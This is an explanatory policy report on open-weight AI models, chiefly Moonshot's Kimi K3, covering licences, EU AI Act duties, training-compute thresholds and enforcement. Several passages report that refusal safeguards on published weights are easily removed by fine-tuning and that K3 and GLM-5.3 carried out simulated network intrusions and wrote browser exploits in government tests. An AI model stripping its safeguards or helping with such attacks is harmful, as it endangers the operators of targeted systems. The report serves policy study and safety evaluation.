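# How the European Union, the United States and China treat the publication of powerful AI model weights

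## What does publishing a model's weights mean, and why do governments care?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions or trillions of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, as Krywko explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Anyone who has the file containing the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model.

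Most companies with very strong models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models, but some publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about their use. Meta helped make the practice popular with its Llama models in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to it with R1 in early 2025. OpenAI and Google now also publish the weights of some of their models, but not of their most capable ones.

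Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, alter and share them, and neither the developer nor a court can recall the copies. Three large jurisdictions have responded differently. The European Union attaches legal duties to a release and lifts some of them for genuinely open models. The United States has no general rule, though members of Congress have proposed several. China supports its open-model developers with public money and political backing, and has begun to discuss limits.

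### Open weights, open source and hosted access

Hosted access means using a model through servers run by its developer or a cloud company. The customer sends text and gets text back, but the weights stay on the servers. This lets the host set terms and cut off people who break them. Databricks, an American company that hosts Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, forbids its customers to use those models to build a competing model, including by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

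"Open source" is an older term from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. In AI, it ought to cover the training data and training code as well, but it rarely does. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), points out that many "open" releases leave these out, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

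The meaning of "open source" varies by country, which causes some confusion. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper People's Daily, says that for AI models the term mainly means open weights. A Chinese official who praises open source is therefore usually praising downloadable weights, and is not promising anything about training data.

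The weights are the part of a model that matters most for risk, because anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it for a new purpose without seeing its original training data.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has done more than any other to make these questions urgent in 2026. Moonshot, founded in 2023, released the model on its own platform on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. White House officials have accused the company of distilling Kimi K3 from a model by the American developer Anthropic. Moonshot had not publicly responded to the accusation when Digital Trends (2026) covered the release.

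K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights). It is a "mixture of experts", in which a router picks 16 of 896 sub-networks for each fragment of text, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). This reduces computation, but the machine still has to hold the whole model, which is a 1.56-terabyte download. Moonshot AI recommends a cluster of 64 or more AI chips in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). Anyone may download K3, but hardly anyone can run it at home. In practice, the release makes the model usable by cloud companies, large firms, well-equipped laboratories and states.

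Moonshot had commercial reasons to give the file away. Within days of the launch, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that open weights let a company in this position use hardware that others have already bought. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022, and Chan thinks the controls make this strategy more attractive but don't fully explain it. Open weights also bring publicity. Graham Webster and Kevin Xu recall in *Kimi's Tightrope* (2026) that the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot opened the later ones.

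The licence is where K3 departs from ordinary open-source practice. Moonshot AI grants everyone the right to use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the model free of charge, in wording close to the permissive MIT licence, and then adds two conditions:

- A company that sells "model as a service" (roughly, one that gives outsiders direct access to the model, for example through a programming interface) needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months.
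- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.

The $20 million in the first condition is the whole group's total revenue. Webster and Xu call the figure "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Meta's Llama licence also requires a commercial agreement, but only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which few have (The Indian Express, 2026). The condition for resellers is also new for Moonshot. The licence for the previous generation, K2, required big users only to display the name, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Willison also credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open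 source". The wording matters legally in Europe, where an exemption in the AI Act depends on a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

Moonshot launched K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the new model is the same size as K3, that its licence has the same revenue and user thresholds, and that access through Moonshot costs a third less.

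### What the developer gives up

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the controls a developer permanently loses by publishing a model's weights. The developer can no longer watch for misuse and interrupt it, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, decide who gets access, or withdraw the model. Copies can run on private machines that nobody monitors.

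A published model keeps only the safeguards its developer trained into it, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. AISI considers such training often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights, and testers have removed the safeguards from open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task, and standard tests often fail to detect this.

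A licence is a weak substitute for control over how a model is used. Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used it anyway, which Özcan and colleagues take as evidence that such clauses are hard to enforce. Moonshot's conditions look more enforceable because they target identifiable cloud companies with legal departments, but they do nothing about private users who keep their use secret.

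Releasing an updated model also does not replace the copies people have already downloaded. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro to limit malicious use. Moonshot reports that the published version solves 81% of the problems in a hard internal test of exploit-writing, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Acting before release is sensible, because an open developer has no control afterward. But the effect in those figures is modest, and anyone who downloaded the older K3 in July still has it.

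### The case for release, and the case against

Lower price is the benefit that people mention first. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models with other hosts, so real costs may differ. An open licence also does not guarantee a lower price. On the day the K3 weights came out, Willison counted seven hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, at $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output.

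Privacy and independence are probably the stronger arguments. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on machines it controls and send no data to the developer. This matters more when the developer is in a country the customer distrusts, and Webster and Xu expect some users to want to run K3 this way for that reason. The developer also cannot suddenly change or retire the customer's copy of the model, which is a large part of the appeal for governments that worry about depending on foreign technology.

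Publishing weights also helps research and adaptation. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including, according to AISI, work by one of its own teams. Developers build derivative models by further training, compressing, merging or distilling existing ones. AI Singapore, for instance, adapted Alibaba's open Qwen model to Southeast Asian languages. People's Daily cites this case to argue that open models give developing countries cheap access to advanced AI, though the newspaper speaks for the Chinese state and has an interest in making that argument.

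Nobody really knows how much open-weight models are worth to the economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the question and had to reason from research on open-source software, which by one estimate accounts for about 2.2% of national output in the long run. The analogy is loose because a programmer can read and fix source code line by line, but nobody can do that with a trillion weights.

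The main argument against releasing weights is that people can misuse them and the developer cannot recall them. Cyberattack is the best-documented danger. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop the attempts. The test network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, and K3 completed the whole attack in only one of ten tries, so the finding justifies at least some concern but does not predict real break-ins. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI added a less artificial case, listed in *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned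 security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Defenders of release can respond that it has led to little large-scale harm so far. Özcan and colleagues conceded in mid-2025 that there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Models have become much stronger since then, so that record comes from weaker systems than those now in circulation.

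A developer can also argue that its own release changes little when a comparable open model is already public. This is often true of a single release, but each developer can make the same argument in turn, and the models available to the public still become more capable. Voluntary restraint has a similar weakness. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent after minimal testing. A common limit would therefore have to come from one or more governments.

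### How far behind are open models?

The stakes of a release depend on how capable open models are compared with closed ones. According to most of the recent estimates, the best open models are months behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it calculated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5, released the same week in April, scored 158.2. Their margins of error overlap (148 to 159 and 155 to 166), so the average over several months is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

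In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, in cyber capabilities only. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws or breaking encryption. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its estimates the gap has narrowed.

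The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train towards, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts that may serve open models badly. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That estimate is at the top of AISI's range and suggests that the gap may have stopped narrowing, at least in this field.

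A gap in months also does not measure the difference in capability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. In its joint test with CAISI, K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far below the strongest models. On average it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a test built from 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

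K3.1 Pro has closed some of this gap, though most of the evidence comes from Moonshot itself. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces the company's results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, the browser test that AISI and CAISI had used, it scores 74.7, compared with 100 for Astra. An outside ranking based on real users' sessions places it first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall.

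AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have something similar without the safeguards. On current estimates, the lag is between about three months and a year. A government that wants to limit what becomes public has to decide before the weights are published, often with little evidence about what the model can do. A government that chooses to prepare for the release instead has more evidence, but not much time.

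### Three things a state can do

A state can regulate the release of model weights by requiring the developer to test the model, document it or reduce certain risks, or by forbidding publication above some level of capability. Such a rule has its full effect only before the weights are uploaded, and the state must be able to enforce it against the developer. China, for example, can enforce a rule against a company in Beijing much more easily than any other government can.

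A government can regulate a model's use through rules for those who run, host or buy it, for example by barring government offices from using it or cloud companies from selling it. These rules still work after the weights are published, although mainly against organisations visible enough to inspect. A cloud company that signs a revenue agreement has dealings with the developer, unlike one that simply downloads a file. Webster and Xu argue that the American government could restrict such an agreement far more easily than a download. K3's licence may therefore make the model easier to regulate, which Moonshot may not have wanted.

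A state can also pay for the work by funding research, providing computing power or repaying part of a developer's computing bill, as some Chinese local governments do with compute vouchers. This funding imposes no duty on anyone who downloads the resulting models, but it affects how many strong models are available to download. The three instruments can also work against each other, within one country or between two. For example, American agencies could stop using K3 while Chinese subsidies still helped pay for its successor.

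## What does EU law require of a developer who publishes weights?

The European Union regulates open-weight models under the AI Act of 2024 rather than a separate law. Most of the Act concerns products that use AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Articles 51 to 55 concern the models that such products are built on. They bind the "provider", roughly the company or person that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. These articles have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, mainly delays the rules for high-risk products. The version that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in November 2025 left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

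The Act's wording is broad, so developers also work from two documents published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets the Act. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A court could still interpret the Act differently. The second document is the Code of Practice, published on 10 July, eight days before the guidelines, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Developers can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act.

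A developer has to work out whether its model is general-purpose, whether it is on the EU market, whether its licence is free and open-source, and whether it carries systemic risk.

### A general-purpose model on the EU market

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. The Commission has added a more concrete test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (a hundred billion trillion arithmetic operations) and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a very large body of text. The test is only an indication, and a model that used more computation but can only transcribe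 speech is still too narrow to qualify.

Well-known open-weight models exceed this threshold easily. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, exceeded it about thirty times over.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's rules apply wherever the developer is established and whether or not it charges for the model. Under the guidelines, uploading the weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market. A company in Beijing that posts weights on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, therefore falls under the Act even if it has no European office or customers.

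The definition covers supply only "in the course of a commercial activity". A firm that gives weights away to win customers clearly meets that condition, and a student who posts an experiment probably doesn't. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

A developer might try to stay outside the Act by barring Europeans from the model. Meta's licences for some Llama models that process images do something similar, withholding rights from people and companies based in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that second company becomes the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but it puts the duties on a company that may know very little about how the model was made, which would make it hard to describe the training data.

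### The four ordinary duties

Article 53 imposes four duties on the provider of any general-purpose model.

1. Write technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's summary, includes among its contents the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, release date and methods of distribution, along with how the developer trained and tested it.
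2. Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the developer must detect and respect any reservation of rights under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, as the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* specifies. That directive lets anyone analyse lawfully accessible works by computer for any purpose, unless the owner has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website.
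4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The open-source exemption lifts the first two duties but not the other two. According to the Act's preamble, those two remain because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright. Someone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and study the architecture, but cannot get a list of the training sources from them.

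The two remaining duties are probably the more uncomfortable ones for many developers. Under the template for the summary, developers list the main collections of data and the websites that supplied most of the scraped text. They also describe any synthetic data, including which other models generated it. Naming those models would be awkward for Moonshot, which the White House has accused of distillation.

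Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing the model on the market. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists this duty alongside the other four. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

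Developers of free and open-source models do not need a representative in the EU, unless the model carries systemic risk. This may be the most valuable part of the exemption for a small foreign team, because it does not have to hire someone in Europe for a model that earns nothing there. The developer must still cooperate with the authorities, but they lose a local contact and may have to send their questions abroad, for example to Hangzhou or San Francisco.

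The table shows how the duties combine.

| Duty | Free and open-source licence, no systemic risk | Any other licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, whatever the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
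| EU representative (developers outside the EU) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

### Which licences qualify

To use the exemption, a developer must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and its use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The common MIT and Apache 2.0 software licences meet this test. Many developers write their own terms, however, and the guidelines list restrictions that disqualify a licence:

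- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its parts
- restrictions on use that begin above a certain number of users
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses

By this list, Meta's Llama licence fails because of its clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The test concerns what the licence permits, regardless of how many companies the clause affects.

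Under the guidelines, a licence can still count as open if it requires users to credit the original developer, or to pass the model on under the same or comparable terms. The guidelines also accept narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. This departs from traditional open-source practice, in which a licence may not forbid any field of use. The Commission evidently did not want to penalise a developer for prohibiting work on biological weapons, for example. It is hard to tell how many uses a licence can prohibit and still count as open.

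A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the model. This includes dual licensing, where academics use the model free and businesses pay. It also includes requiring customers to buy something else, such as a support contract, to get or run the model. Making access depend on users' personal data counts too, unless the developer needs the data only for purposes such as security.

A company that publishes weights under an open licence can also sell hosted access to the same model and still qualify for the exemption, because nobody has to buy the hosting to use the weights. If selling optional services disqualified a company, the exemption would exclude most companies that publish strong models, since nearly all of them sell hosting, and would cover mainly universities, charities and hobbyists.

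The guidelines therefore favour developers who publish without conditions and earn money in other ways. A developer who wants a share of what others earn from hosting the model has to put that in the licence, and so loses the exemption. *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy BDO, calls the exemptions limited, which seems fair because they spare developers some paperwork and the cost of a representative, but not the copyright duties.

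### Systemic risk and the 10^25 line

The exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the preamble, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse such a model from the rules. Letting anyone inspect a published model that helps with cyberattacks also doesn't reduce the danger, because anyone can use the model to carry out an attack.

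Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicative threshold for general-purpose models, is presumed to be among the most capable and therefore to carry systemic risk. The total includes all the compute the developer used to make the model more capable before deployment, including for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

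The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company has to reserve computing power well before a large training run, so it usually knows in advance that it will cross the threshold. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for models that the developer plans to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

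In its notification, a developer can argue that its model exceptionally carries no systemic risk despite its training compute, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results, the number of parameters and the number of users. The user criterion fits open weights poorly. The Act presumes a large effect on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there, but a company that downloads the weights from a repository does not register with the developer.

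Compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before release, without any dispute over which tests to run. But it becomes a worse measure of danger over time, because a fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that there will be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their day. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Until it does, an open developer will find it harder each year to publish a competitive model without taking on the heaviest duties.

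Dangerous models can also fall below the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

### What the heaviest duties mean for public weights

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

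The Code of Practice turns these into detailed commitments. A signatory writes a general safety framework and then a report on each model, which it sends to the AI Office around the time it puts the model on the market. The report covers at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation of people. A developer who doesn't sign can comply by other means, but must show that they are adequate.

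Evaluation suits open weights best, because most of it happens before release. The Code requires testers to try about as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as realistic attackers would. For an open model, that should include retraining it, since attackers will have the weights. Some users will remove the model's refusals within days, so testing only the version that refuses doesn't cover the model those users will have.

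Reducing risk is harder. The Code requires safeguards to be robust against attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning, given how the developer intends to distribute the model. Its examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, filtering the training data, and giving access in stages. Only the developer's own service is sure to have the input and output filters, and refusal training is often easy to remove once the weights are public. That mostly leaves work on the training data and the decision about whether to publish at all. Moonshot's own figures for K3.1 Pro, the version trained without cybersecurity data, suggest that filtering the training data helps only modestly when the model is otherwise good at programming.

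Read strictly, the Code could stop a release. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. With open weights, the judgement has to be right the first time. The developer makes that judgement itself, though, against criteria it wrote in its own framework. The AI Office can question the result, but neither the Act nor the Code requires developers to get the Office's approval before uploading weights.

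Monitoring is weaker still. For published weights, the Code suggests methods that don't require access to the running copies, such as bug bounties, reporting channels, and checking public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death. If the copy involved was on a private server, the developer may never learn of its role, and the deadline would then never start.

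Under the Code, a signatory must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. This protection matters because a thief could release the model before the developer has finished testing it. There is no point in guarding the file once anyone can download it.

The Code also excuses a developer from the security commitment if its model is less capable than some model whose weights are already public. The reasoning is that a thief gains nothing by stealing the weaker model. An open release can therefore reduce the security duties of closed developers whose models it surpasses. This seems sensible when the open model is better at everything, but less so when it is better at programming and the closed model is better at, say, biology. Developers will also have an incentive to interpret the comparison in their own favor.

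Under the Code, developers of closed models prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms of service. An open-source developer only has to warn users against such uses in the documentation, because a binding prohibition might conflict with the openness of the licence.

### Working Kimi K3 through the test

Kimi K3 shows how the questions combine. What follows is an estimate from published facts, and the Commission could reach a different conclusion.

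K3 is clearly a general-purpose model because it writes text and code and was trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP on any plausible assumption. It has been on the EU market since 27 July 2026 at the latest, when Moonshot AI put the weights on Hugging Face. Moonshot had sold hosted access since 16 July, and if European customers could use that service, the duties began then. No open-source exemption could have applied during those eleven days, because Moonshot had not yet released the model under any public licence.

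The licence very probably fails the test. Moonshot requires all but the smallest hosting companies to sign an agreement with it. That agreement is a separate commercial licence for a particular use, which the guidelines list as disqualifying, and it also looks like a way of charging for the model. The requirement to display the name "Kimi K3" in very large products is less of a problem, because it resembles the credit that open licences are allowed to require.

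The K3 licence no longer uses the name "modified MIT" (Willison 2026), which fits its legal position. K2, whose licence required no separate agreement, could probably have claimed the exemption, but K3 and K3.1 Pro, whose licences share the same thresholds, cannot. Moonshot would therefore owe all four duties of Article 53 and need a representative in the EU, even if neither model posed systemic risk.

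The remaining question is whether K3 crosses 10^25 FLOP. A standard approximation gives the compute for training a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. In a mixture of experts like K3, only the active parameters count, because the others aren't used for that token.

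Moonshot AI does not say in K3's model card how many tokens it trained the model on. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each trillion training tokens takes about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens.

Moonshot's earlier models suggest how many tokens K3 was likely trained on. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) states that the company trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 had only 32 billion active parameters, which puts its training compute at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. The same number of tokens would put K3 at 9.7 × 10^24, about 3% below the threshold. But Moonshot went on to make K2.5 by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. If K3 received as many tokens as K2 and K2.5 together, its total would be about 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the threshold.

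The lower figure covers only pre-training, while the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Moonshot made K3 for long programming and research tasks, which models usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many tasks and train on the results. This training could easily add the missing 3%. The guidelines allow developers to estimate their compute to within 30%, so even a figure of 9.7 × 10^24 would be too close to the threshold for Moonshot to rule out having crossed it. K3 is therefore probably a model with presumed systemic risk. It would be clearly below the threshold only if its training run were much smaller than those of its predecessors.

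The case is stronger if Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, because the guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The compute used to train K3 would then be added to the compute used for K3.1 Pro.

The number of operations is a rather poor guide to what K3 can do. Moonshot claims that K3's new architecture gets about 2.5 times as much out of training as K2's, a gain the formula doesn't account for. A commenter on *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a LessWrong post, estimated before the weights came out that having so many inactive parameters is worth about a sixfold increase in compute. Both figures are uncertain, especially the second, since the commenter had to guess at the model's design. But both suggest that K3 is likely to be more capable than an older model with the same number of operations.

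Moonshot could accept the calculation and argue that K3 is an exception. The joint test by AISI and CAISI would help, since it found K3 far weaker at cyberattack than the strongest models. But Moonshot would have trouble persuading the Commission that K3 is not among the most capable models, because it advertises K3 as level with the best. Its model card gives K3 a score of 88.3 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 88.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8.

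If the presumption holds, Moonshot should have notified the Commission before it finished training, and it must also meet the Article 55 duties. There is little public evidence that it prepared for this. *On Kimi K3* found almost nothing about risks or safeguards in the launch post and assumes that Moonshot will not comply with EU rules in practice. That is an opinion, and Moonshot could have submitted a notification or written a model report without the public knowing. However, the Act requires a public summary of training data, and anyone can check whether Moonshot has published one.

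### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

In principle, people who download K3 and adapt it become responsible for the adapted model under the Act when their change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again use compute as the test, so a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Hardly anyone who adapts a large model currently comes near that threshold, but BDO describes it as a forward-looking approach that allows for growth in the compute modifiers use.

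For example, if training K3 took 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching it would take further training on more than 5 trillion tokens. A company that adapts K3 to legal work with a billion tokens of court documents would use about a five-thousandth of that compute. If the modifier cannot find out the original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

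A modifier that crosses the threshold has limited duties for an ordinary model. It must document its own changes and the data it added, but not the original developer's work. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for the new model.

This protects the many small firms that fine-tune open models. A European company with a few staff could not evaluate whether a model of K3's size could help with biological weapons, and if it had to, it would probably use hosted access to a closed model instead. But the test doesn't cover some of the changes that matter most for safety. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, and merging two models or compressing one can take almost none. Someone who publishes a version of K3 that will attempt any cyberattack has changed its risk far more than the company that taught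 it court procedure, yet neither is a provider under the compute test.

The Commission could still apply the broader principle to such a case, because the compute test is only indicative, but it would first have to find the person responsible, who may be anonymous. The original developer's duty is the more practical safeguard, since a developer who follows the Code has to consider before release how easily others could retrain the model for harm.

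## What can the EU do when an open model breaks its rules?

For a year, developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act, but the European Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, restrict and fine. Both the duties and these powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

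The EU cannot yet enforce its rules against some older models. Under the timetable in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, Moonshot has until 2 August 2027 to document Kimi K2's training data, because it released the model in July 2025, just before the duties began. This grace period does not apply to Kimi K3.

### From a letter to a fine

The Commission usually starts with a request under Article 91 for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. These requests matter for open models too, because the weights do not reveal the training data.

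If the answers are not sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and whatever else the developer's own staff can use. It may also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

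The Commission can evaluate an open model much more easily because it can download the weights without asking. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, already runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and has not negotiated special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing several. A Commission spokesman described the Centre's work as comparative research that also covers American and European models, so it is not an enforcement step. But it shows that a developer in Beijing cannot block an evaluation by not responding. Staffing may limit evaluations more than access does. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect, as Stan reported in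 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

Next come measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, which reproduces the text of the Act, the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with the ordinary duties, such as publishing the training-data summary
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level
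- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Before the Commission acts, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

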